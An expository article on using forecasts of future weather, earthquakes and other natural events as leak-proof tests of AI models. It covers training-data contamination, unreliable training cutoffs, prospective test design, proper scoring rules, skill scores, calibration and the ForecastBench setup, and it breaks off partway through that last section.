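# Forecasts of future natural events as leak-proof tests of AI models

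## Leaked test answers and events that have not happened yet

Researchers usually measure an AI model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. This works only if the model has not already been exposed to the answers. Language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text, much of it from the public internet, where most benchmarks are also available. If a benchmark's answers, or text that reveals them, enter a model's training data, a high score may reflect little more than recall. Researchers call this problem contamination.

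One remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet, because their outcomes cannot be in any training set. A tester can ask how warm Paris will be next Tuesday, whether a large earthquake will strike Japan this year, or whether the Sun will produce a strong flare tomorrow, and then score the forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services have checked their forecasts against outcomes since the nineteenth century. AI researchers now do the same with language models and with systems built for a single forecasting task.

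### How answers get into training data

The crudest way for a test to leak is for exact copies of its questions to end up in a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. One of the datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since corrected the error.

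Paraphrased test questions are harder to catch than exact copies because developers' standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that are worded differently from a test question but give a model everything it needs to solve it. They compared each test question with all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the earlier text, then had another language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

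The duplicates also raise scores. When the researchers added them to a model's training data at about the rate they had found in real training data, four items in 10,000, accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions that had no duplicate in the added data. The gains in their experiments mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, but this evidence is weaker for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test, which left little room to see a difference. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) identifies fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic training data as other sources of leaked test content that remain after exact copies are removed.

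A drop in accuracy on reworded questions can have causes other than memorization, although testers often treat it as a sign that the model had memorized the originals. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also often fail the original wording and then succeed on the paraphrase, which memorization cannot explain. A comparison between models can still be valid when scores are contaminated. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites earlier work in which inflated scores did not always change the ranking.

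Questions about dated facts can leak by a third route, even when the training data contain no copy of the test. A question about US inflation in June 2023 leaks as soon as the training data include a later news story that gives the figure, and a developer could remove such facts only by removing the news. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They set aside the figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the rest, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Past weather leaks in the same way, through station tables, reports of heat waves and encyclopedia articles about hurricanes.

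### Why a training cutoff is a weak guarantee

Most developers publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly end. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may still have seen the outcomes of later events. Developers publish the date to warn users that answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that a test is free of leaked answers. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while later stages add newer material.

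Their main example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when the US and Chinese presidents met in 2023, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers changed its instructions to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, which officials had announced only on November 8. This looks like a leak, but the researchers could not confirm it. In October, newspapers had discussed a November visit, so the answer may have been a guess.

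Tests suggest that a model's knowledge can fall off well before its stated cutoff, and sometimes in more than one step. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked dozens of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for the dates at which accuracy dropped. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff listed in the paper, and the model's own answer for its cutoff was September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023.

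These gaps are mostly harmless, because knowledge thinned out before the stated date and not after it. But they show that the date only loosely describes what a model has retained, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it. Measurements this coarse could also miss a small amount of later text. Asking the model what it knows does not help much. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts, but it answered correctly on 61% of those it said it did not know.

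*WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes any question that opened before the tested model's training cutoff. Even if the cutoff date is accurate, the training text may contain early signs of the answer to such a question. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs appeared to forecast much better than they actually did.

A model's release date is a firmer bound on what it learned in training than its stated cutoff, as Paleka and colleagues point out, because most developers do not alter a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of specifications, gives a training cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on June 9, 2026. A cautious tester would treat events from the five months in between as possibly known to the model. If the model can search the web, neither date offers protection, and the forecast has to be made before the event.

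### The steps of a prospective test

In a prospective test, the tester records forecasts before the outcome exists and scores them afterwards. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster.

1. **Write the question.** One measurement should be enough to decide it. "Will it be warm in Paris next week?" fails. "Will the temperature at Charles de Gaulle Airport exceed 18°C on April 15?" passes.
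2. **Name the instrument or catalogue that will settle it.** This includes the version of the record, because agencies revise their data. Seismologists often adjust an earthquake's magnitude in the days after it, and a small adjustment can carry it across a threshold. Qian and colleagues score against the first published value. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a regularly renewed set of forecasting questions, use the latest available one. Either rule works if the tester fixes it in advance.
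3. **Record the forecast with a timestamp.** Someone other than the forecaster should keep the record, and it should hold every forecast, so that nobody can publish only the successes. A forecaster who wants secrecy can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast first and the forecast itself later.
4. **Wait.** Nobody may edit the forecast in the meantime.
5. **Score.** The tester applies a rule that rewards honest probabilities and sets the result beside a reference forecast, such as the historical average for that date.

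Karger and colleagues write that the outcome of a question about a future event cannot have leaked into training data "by construction". Developers, who have a financial incentive to tune their models to a test, also have less room to do so. The drawback is that the outcome can take months or years to arrive, and once it is public, the question can no longer be used for a clean test. Many researchers therefore use backtests, which pose questions about past events as if from an earlier date. However, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models told to ignore what happened later still benefit from that information.

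### The case for natural events

Most existing forecasting tests for language models use questions about other future events, such as elections, wars and share prices. The strongest case for using natural events instead rests on four features: instruments settle the answer, the supply of questions does not run out, long records give base rates (how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past), and forecasters cannot influence the outcome.

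A thermometer or seismograph gives a number, which a tester can compare with a threshold without using judgment. Answers to questions about human affairs often depend on wording, such as whether a truce counts as a ceasefire. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways. When researchers have used AI search to settle questions automatically, 1 to 5% of the answers have been wrong. Some questions about human affairs are easy to settle, though. A closing share price is as unambiguous as a temperature, and most election results are clear within days.

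Natural events supply new test questions more steadily than elections do. Thousands of weather stations report every day, and seismic networks detect small earthquakes around the clock. National elections come every few years, and a single result can decide many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who treats one outcome of a presidential election as certain, and bets every related question on it, is more likely to top the ranking than one who reports honest probabilities. Weather questions are not independent either, since one heat wave can settle a hundred of them. But weather patterns pass, and a tester can reduce the overlap by spreading questions over continents and seasons. Markets also produce new prices every trading day, but a crash moves most of them together.

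Long records let testers calculate what a forecaster with no special skill would have scored. Many weather stations have more than a century of daily readings, while the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, under changing rules and with changing parties. Share prices also have long histories, but traders study them and act on what they find, so old patterns tend to fade. Natural base rates can drift too. Because the climate is warming, the average of the past century is a poor guide to next summer's heat, so a careful tester would use recent decades or correct for the trend.

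The last feature is probably the most important. A forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains, but a published market forecast can move the price it concerns. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this feedback among the risks, though it adds that no existing test has yet demonstrated it for AI forecasters. People can also have inside information about human events, but not about next month's storms. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader made more than $500,000 with suspiciously well-timed bets on the removal of Venezuela's president and on an Iran ceasefire.

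The same NPR story also contains the best counterexample. A Polymarket user bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 18°C on April 15, 2026. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a spike that no other station in the area registered, and the user made $21,398. The French weather service complained to the police, who opened an investigation, and online observers suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a hair dryer. Polymarket then switched to a sensor at another airport. A tester can guard against such tampering by requiring that neighboring stations agree.

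Wildfires are a more serious exception, because people can start them. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reported experts' warnings that such bets could end in disaster. Nine Democratic senators then told the US regulator of these markets that wildfire contracts could encourage arson, according to *Des sénateurs démocrates s'inquiètent des paris sur les incendies de forêt* (Carter, 2026). A research test with no money at stake gives people far less reason to start a fire, but wildfires are still a poor choice for a test that no one should be able to influence.

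### What a model can have before the event

The outcome of a future natural event cannot have leaked, but a good deal of useful information about it may already be in a model's training data or available through search. Karger and colleagues claim only that the outcome cannot have leaked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduces a live forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena, goes further and describes forecasting tasks as "free from data contamination or overfitting". That broader claim is false for natural events.

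Some training data consists of computed predictions of future events. For example, astronomers publish tables of eclipses for centuries to come, and a model that repeats a line from such a table will be right. The answer has effectively leaked, although the event has not happened yet.

Expert forecasts are another source of leakage, because a model with web access can copy tomorrow's forecast from the national weather service. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with prediction markets. A model that copies the crowd's probability will match the crowd, so claiming that it has reached human performance is circular. They propose giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the model improves on it. The same approach would work with a weather service's forecast.

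No filter can or should remove base rates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used language models to check search results for leaked information. One checker flagged a page because it described the weather in June 2025, after the March 2025 cutoff. A second checker correctly identified the page as giving only the typical weather for June. Such a page is climatology, the forecast that repeats the historical distribution for a place and time of year. Someone could have written it decades earlier, and it still helps with a question about next June.

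Using any of this material is legitimate, and good human forecasters do it all the time. But it changes what a score means, because a model that has merely looked something up deserves no credit for working it out. A tester has to compare the model's score with what a forecaster would have scored using only the table, the official forecast or the historical average.

### How far ahead nature can be predicted

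How much is already known about a future natural event depends on its physics. The Earth and Moon move so regularly that astronomers can time an eclipse decades ahead to within a minute. A question about an eclipse therefore tests whether a model can recall or compute the answer, but it barely tests whether the model can forecast under uncertainty.

Small errors in measuring the atmosphere's present state grow from day to day, and after roughly two weeks a forecast for a particular day is generally no better than climatology, the historical record for that time of year. Averages over a week or a season stay somewhat predictable for longer because ocean temperatures change slowly and influence the weather. Weather is unusually convenient for testing because a tester can move from nearly certain outcomes to nearly unpredictable ones by changing only the lead time, the interval between the forecast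 and the event.

Earthquakes are among the hardest natural events to predict. No known method reliably predicts the time, place and size of a large earthquake. Seismologists can estimate how often a region produces one, and they can say that more shocks are likely soon after a large one. Beyond that, the best available forecast is the base rate, and any forecast that departs from it scores worse on average.

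Such a question therefore tests whether a model's stated probabilities reflect how little anyone can know. This is narrower than forecasting skill, but not trivial. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that leading models gave probabilities on prediction markets that were higher than the observed frequencies, and that models that reasoned at greater length were worse calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities agreed less with observed frequencies. A model that reasons its way to a 40% chance of a major earthquake next month, when the record supports 1%, has a fault worth finding. Finding it takes many such questions, because a single month without a major earthquake is compatible with both probabilities.

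### Language models and specialized systems

A storm forecast tests different things in a weather model and a language model. Specialized weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast are trained on decades of gridded weather data and compute the future state of the atmosphere from its present state. A language model is trained mostly on text. Without a search tool or fresh data, it doesn't have today's weather, so its forecast for next Tuesday in Paris can be little more than what is typical there at that time of year.

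A specialized system can have an unfair advantage even if its training data include no written accounts of a storm. This happens if the data include the year of the test, or if its developers chose among several versions by checking which did best on that year. A prospective test rules out both problems, as well as the subtler one of using corrected or completed data that no forecaster could have had at the time.

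According to Xu and colleagues, no system based on a language model matches the specialized models at numerical weather prediction. A language model can, however, call a specialized model as a tool and pass on its forecast, in which case the accuracy belongs to the tool. Studies disagree on whether the language model adds anything. Xu and colleagues describe one study of forecasting systems built around language models in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A larger re-evaluation found that the language models did contribute, and attributed the earlier result to the limited scale of the experiments. The two studies used different protocols, so neither settles the question. For weather, an informative comparison would run the combined system and the specialized model alone on the same future days, with the same observations.

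## Scoring rules and what a base-rate forecast earns

A prospective test produces a list of forecast probabilities and a list of outcomes. A scoring rule combines them into a single number, usually an average penalty per question. Under some rules, and on some sets of questions, a forecaster who knows only an event's base rate scores very well.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Testers average these scores over all questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

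The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most for confident mistakes. Someone who says 99.9% and is wrong gets just under the worst possible Brier score of 1, but a logarithmic score of 6.9. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however good their other forecasts are.

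Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p. By the forecaster's own lights, the penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

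The last term does not depend on the reported probability p. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than the honest forecast q makes the expected score worse. The rule is therefore strictly proper. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which also holds only at p = q.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), consider the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is linear in p, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% would do best to say 0%.

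Accuracy is the share of forecasts that fall on the correct side of 50%, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the same expected accuracy by saying 30%, 0% or 49%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore classes accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score but other forecasts can match it. This matters a great deal for natural hazards, because the chance of a damaging earthquake or a major solar flare on a given day is nearly always below 50%. Every sensible forecast then falls on the same side of 50% and gets the same accuracy.

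### Ordered categories and quantities

Many forecasts of nature cover more than two outcomes, as when a seasonal forecast gives probabilities for a cool, a normal and a warm summer. The ranked probability score treats such ordered categories as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary between them (was the summer cool? was it cool or normal?), and adds up the squared errors. Some versions then divide by the number of boundaries.

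Suppose the summer turns out warm, and two forecasters each gave that outcome 40%. The first put the remaining 60% on a normal summer, and the second put it on a cool one. Their logarithmic scores are the same because that score depends only on the 40%. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, also rewards putting probability close to the outcome. The first forecaster has errors of 0 and 0.6 at the two boundaries and scores 0.36, while the second has an error of 0.6 at both and scores 0.72.

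For a quantity such as temperature, the number of boundaries can grow without limit. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe as the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued variables. It is the Brier score for the question "will the value be at or below x?", added up over every possible x:

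CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and the second term is 1 once x reaches the observed value y and 0 before that. The score comes out in the units of the forecast. If the forecaster names a single number, it is simply the size of the error.

Weather services usually issue an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. The CRPS of an ensemble is the average distance from its members to the observation, minus half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance to itself. If one run gives 20°C, another gives 24°C, and the thermometer reads 24°C, the average error is 2 degrees and half the average distance between members is 1 degree, so the score is 1 degree. A single forecast of 22°C, the average of the two runs, would have scored 2 degrees.

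The CRPS is a poor measure of how well forecasts predict extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any forecast distribution, there is another with nearly the same expected score but a different tail (the part that describes the rarest values). Proper scores in general have this limit.

### Ten events in a hundred days

To see what these rules measure, suppose that thunderstorms occur at an airport on 10 of 100 days, and that three forecasters give a probability for each day. The first always says 0%. The second knows the base rate and always says 10%. The third can partly tell risky days from safe ones, and says 50% on 12 days, 6 of which have storms, and 4/88, or about 4.5%, on the other 88 days, 4 of which have storms.

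| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 90% | 0.100 | −0.11 | infinite |
| Always 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 50% on 12 days, 4.5% on 88 | 90% | 0.068 | 0.24 | 0.246 |

All three have the same accuracy (counting a forecast of 50% as a yes), although only the third uses any information about particular days. The Brier score ranks them correctly. Still, a reader who saw only "0.090" would probably think it excellent, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

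The skill score corrects this impression by comparing a forecaster with a reference forecast. It is usually 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the forecaster's average score and B_ref is the reference's. A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Here the reference is climatology, a constant forecast of 10%. The third forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.068/0.090, or about 0.24.

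A skill of 0.24 may be the highest that any forecaster could have achieved. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that a perfect score is usually unattainable because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. If nobody could have given better probabilities than 50% and 4.5% on those days, the third forecaster made no mistakes and still fell 0.76 short of a perfect score.

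Persistence, the forecast that current conditions will continue, is a common alternative to climatology as a reference, and some testers use random guesses. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score of the usual kind, an average over separate forecasts, can give every unskilled forecaster the same result, so there is no single zero point for skill. In the example, constant forecasts of 0%, 10% and 50% require no knowledge of the day, yet they score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.25. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best of the unskilled forecasts, which is a sensible rule for language models too.

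### Calibration and resolution

The second and third forecasters are both perfectly calibrated. It stormed on 10% of the days when the second said 10%, on half the days when the third said 50%, and on 4 of the 88 days when the third said 4/88. Calibration therefore cannot distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who has memorized how often storms occur. The third forecaster differs from the second in resolution, the ability to separate days when a storm is likely from days when it is not.

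In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into parts that measure these qualities. Sort the forecasts by their stated probability. Let P_k be the k-th distinct value, n_k the number of times the forecaster used it, f_k the share of those occasions on which the event happened, and f the share over all N occasions. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

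- reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the event and equals the score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency. It is 0.09 for all three forecasters above. The one who always says 0% has a reliability term of 0.01, which raises the score to 0.10. The one who always says 10% has reliability and resolution terms of zero, so the score stays at 0.09. The third also has a reliability term of zero, but a resolution of 0.022 lowers the score to 0.068.

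Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation than Murphy's that also shows what the terms mean. It replaces each forecast with the frequency observed when the forecaster gave that value. Reliability is how much this correction improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always forecasting the overall frequency. The same subtraction works for the CRPS and other scores.

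The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle always fix poor reliability but cannot improve resolution. If storms follow 30% of the forecasts in which a model gave them a 60% chance, a tester can relabel those forecasts as 30%. But if storms are equally common whatever probability the model gives, relabeling can only turn every forecast into the base rate.

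With few forecasts, the split into reliability and resolution is uncertain. Siegert took 27 yearly forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the previous one. Sorting them into five groups gave a reliability term, which measures miscalibration, of 0.022, while fitting a smooth curve to the same forecasts gave 0.010. If a tester corrects forecasts for miscalibration and then scores them on the outcomes used to make the correction, the score will be too optimistic, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*.

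Paleka and colleagues give an example in which calibration seems to favor the less useful forecaster. A test asks, for each of 100 cardinals in a conclave, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because one of the five front-runners, or 20%, is elected and none of the other 95 is.

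The example shows the risk of using calibration alone, but it partly reflects the tiny sample. One success in five is consistent with a true chance of 10%, and the second, informed forecaster might be well calibrated over many conclaves. The Brier score ranks the two forecasters correctly even in this small sample. The one who says 1% for everyone scores 0.0099, and the informed one scores about 0.0085, a skill of 0.14.

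### How the choice of questions changes a score

A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a 50% event, 0.09 for a 10% event and 0.0099 for a 1% event. A tester can therefore substantially raise or lower the average score by changing the mix of questions. A model that repeats the base rate of rare floods will appear far more accurate than a skilled forecaster who gets 0.15 on even-odds questions about tomorrow's rain. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, similarly warns in its guide to checking forecasts that forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather was easy to predict.

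Lead time has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before, so differences in raw Brier scores across lead times reflect both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the event. The paper therefore scores the betting market's forecast at the same moment as a reference, and drops forecasts made in the last three hours.

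Selection can also help a forecaster who knows nothing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 models on events in simulated worlds, where the true probability q of each event is known, so it could measure the excess Brier score, the part of the penalty that comes from the gap between the forecast p and q. In one set of questions, the selection spread q evenly between 0 and 1. Always forecasting 50% is a strong strategy on such a set because it is never off by more than 50 percentage points. Its excess score was 0.075, better than that of every model, and the models averaged 0.141. Reweighting to reduce the effect of the even spread worsened its score to 0.096, but it still beat every model, so the selection explains only part of its lead.

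Averaging scores over questions with different base rates can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but states only the base rate on the even-odds questions. This lowers the score on the rare-event questions from 0.0475 to 0, for an overall average of 0.125. A second forecaster states only the base rate on the rare-event questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, for an average of about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though perfect foresight of rare events is far more impressive. Perfect forecasts of the rare events improve on the base rate by only 0.0475 per question, so any larger average improvement on the even-odds questions outweighs them.

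Whether this is a fault depends on what the test is for. Someone deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella cares about even-odds questions, while an emergency planner would much rather have the forecaster who foresees rare disasters.

### Weak references

A skill score depends on the reference forecast used to calculate it. Siegert compared a US climate model's forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature from 1983 to 2009 with two simple alternatives. The model's CRPS was 0.138 degrees, while climatology's was 0.215, giving the model a skill of about 0.36. But the summers followed a clear trend, so the long-run average was a poor guide. A persistence forecast based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179, and the model's skill against that reference was only about 0.23. Siegert recommends using as the reference the best forecast that would be easily available without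 the system being tested.

Some references are much weaker than climatology. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays past events to AI agents, reports what it calls a Brier skill score, but on its scale a forecaster who declines to answer scores zero. In its worked example, an agent that gives 55% to the team that won the Super Bowl, and 35% in total to two others, scores 0.725. By the same formula, the constant 10% forecast for the thunderstorms, with the remaining 90% on "no storm", would score 0.82, even though its skill against climatology is zero. The formula still rewards honest probabilities and can rank agents, but a reader used to weather forecasts would badly misread the number.

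Climatology becomes a weak reference if the tester lumps together places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where the weather is random. The best possible forecast is each island's own base rate, so skill should be zero. If, for example, a warm day has a 90% chance on one island and a 10% chance on the other, forecasting those rates scores 0.09 on each. But if the tester pools the islands, the overall frequency is 50%, the reference scores 0.25, and the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.64. In their simulations, the false skill grew as the two climates moved apart.

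The effect is also large in real data. Hamill and Juras evaluated 25 winters of US rain forecasts using a common score for yes-or-no forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often it rains there and averaged the results.

A test for language models could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it includes questions on whether the temperature will pass 30°C in Cairo and in Oslo, and uses one pooled frequency as the reference for both. A model would then get credit for reproducing a fact found in any encyclopedia, that Cairo is hotter than Oslo.

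### Testing the remedies

The mixed set of 100 questions is convenient for testing the usual remedies. The logarithmic scores in the table below are based on the assumption that the second forecaster's score of 0.15 comes from well-calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%.

| Measure | Perfect on rare events | Better on even-odds questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
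| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.347 | 0.338 |
| Skill score over all questions | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two groups' skill scores | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Turning the overall average into a skill score does not change the forecasters' ranking, even with the correct base rate as the reference for each question, because the even-odds questions still supply most of the total. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, but this is of limited help here. The two forecasters' logarithmic scores are nearly equal, though the second forecaster's is still better, and both forecasters are well calibrated. Reporting several metrics is more useful for exposing particular faults, such as a single reckless forecast of 0%. However, a disagreement between metrics does not always indicate such a fault, because different proper scores may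 rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

Only grouping by base rate reverses the order. The first forecaster has a skill of 1 on the rare questions and 0 on the others, while the second has 0 on the rare questions and 0.4 on the others. Hamill and Juras recommend such grouping if there are enough forecasts. They also suggest avoiding the problem by asking about events that are equally common everywhere. A tester could ask whether Cairo and Oslo will each exceed the temperature that the city passes on one day in ten at that time of year, instead of using 30°C for both. But that may not be the question people want answered.

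The drawback of grouping is that each group contains fewer events. With 50 questions at a 5% base rate, there is about an 8% chance that none of the events happens. The base-rate forecaster then scores 0.0025, and someone who said 10% throughout scores 0.01, for a skill of −3, which can badly distort an average across groups.

Even without such accidents, skill scores are biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two forecasters who predict a quantity with random errors that are equally large on average. The expected skill of one relative to the other should be zero, but with ten forecasts each it is −0.25. Estimating the base rate from the test outcomes also gives the reference forecast information that no forecaster had. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that the skill score is then no longer strictly a proper score, though this problem disappears in large samples. Estimating the base rate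 from a long record that predates the test avoids both difficulties.

Wheatcroft's alternative is to report the plain difference between two average scores, which has no such bias. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, score language models this way, by subtracting their Brier score from that of a human crowd. They also show that a squared penalty is very sensitive to leaked answers in a backtest. If a leak moves a forecast halfway from its original value to the true outcome, the penalty falls by three quarters, so even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score.

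Other researchers adjust scores for the difficulty of each question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* subtracts an estimate of difficulty based on how all the tested methods did on the question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of the competing systems. It also sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain the systems' combined forecast was, without using the outcomes, so a surprising result can't make a question count as hard. Such adjustments allow a fair comparison of systems that answered different questions. If every system answered the same questions, the adjustments subtract the same amount from each score and don't change the ranking. They also don't show whether the whole field is better than the base rate.

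No adjustment makes up for having too few questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study of luck in prediction tournaments, shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ (the square root of the average squared difference), the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N independent questions is less than δ/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, so the gap should exceed 0.02, or two standard deviations, before it is treated as evidence that one forecaster is better. Smaller gaps can still decide tournaments, where some entrants do better by choosing forecasts to win than by reporting their honest probabilities.

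In the thunderstorm example, the third forecaster's probabilities typically differ from the constant 10% by about 0.15, measured in the same way, so the threshold is about 0.03. The actual gap is 0.022, so by this cautious test, 100 days are too few to show that the third forecaster will keep the lead. The storm counts are stronger evidence of resolution, which a tester who looks only at average scores can miss. If the chance had been 10% every day, 6 or more storms on the 12 high-risk days would occur only about once in 1,800 trials.

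### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities only if the record of outcomes is correct. Suppose a share η of outcomes is recorded as their opposite. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q then does best to report the probability that the record will show the event, which is q + η(1 − 2q). If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% does best to report about 1.1%.

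This is also true of the Brier score, but the effect is small. A forecaster who reports the honest 0.1% has an expected Brier score less than 1% worse than one who reports 1.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster does about 27% worse, because each wrongly recorded event adds a penalty of 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite penalty from a single such error.

Paleka and colleagues work out a milder case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster still gains by never going below a floor of 2η/(1 + 2η), where η is the share of outcomes recorded wrongly, or above the matching ceiling. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, the floor is about 9%, and the expected logarithmic score improves only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545. The distortion is therefore serious mainly in tests with many near-certain questions, as daily questions about earthquakes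 or strong solar flares tend to be.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly over the questions, which is unlikely for instrument records. A revised magnitude changes the answer only for earthquakes close to the threshold, while a faulty thermometer can spoil every question about one station for weeks. A tester who wants to use the logarithmic score can announce a floor in advance, such as 0.1%, and score any lower forecast as 0.1%. This limits the penalty from a bad record, but it also gives a correct forecast of one in a million the same score as a forecast of one in a thousand.

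## ForecastBench and its questions about temperatures in France

ForecastBench runs large-scale prospective tests in which language models and people answer the same kinds of questions. Most of the questions concern wars, markets, elections and sport. A small group is about whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecasts are due.

### How a round works

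Every day at midnight UTC, a program adds new questions to a bank and updates the answers to old ones. Some are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability. The program writes the others, called dataset questions, by filling in templates from public records of such things as conflicts, share prices and temperatures.

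Every two weeks, the organizers draw a question set from this bank. They do this ten days before the forecasts are due, to leave time to survey people on 200 of the questions. In the original design by Karger and colleagues, the set had 1,000 questions and model teams had 24 hours to answer them, which made it impractical for people to answer on a model's behalf.

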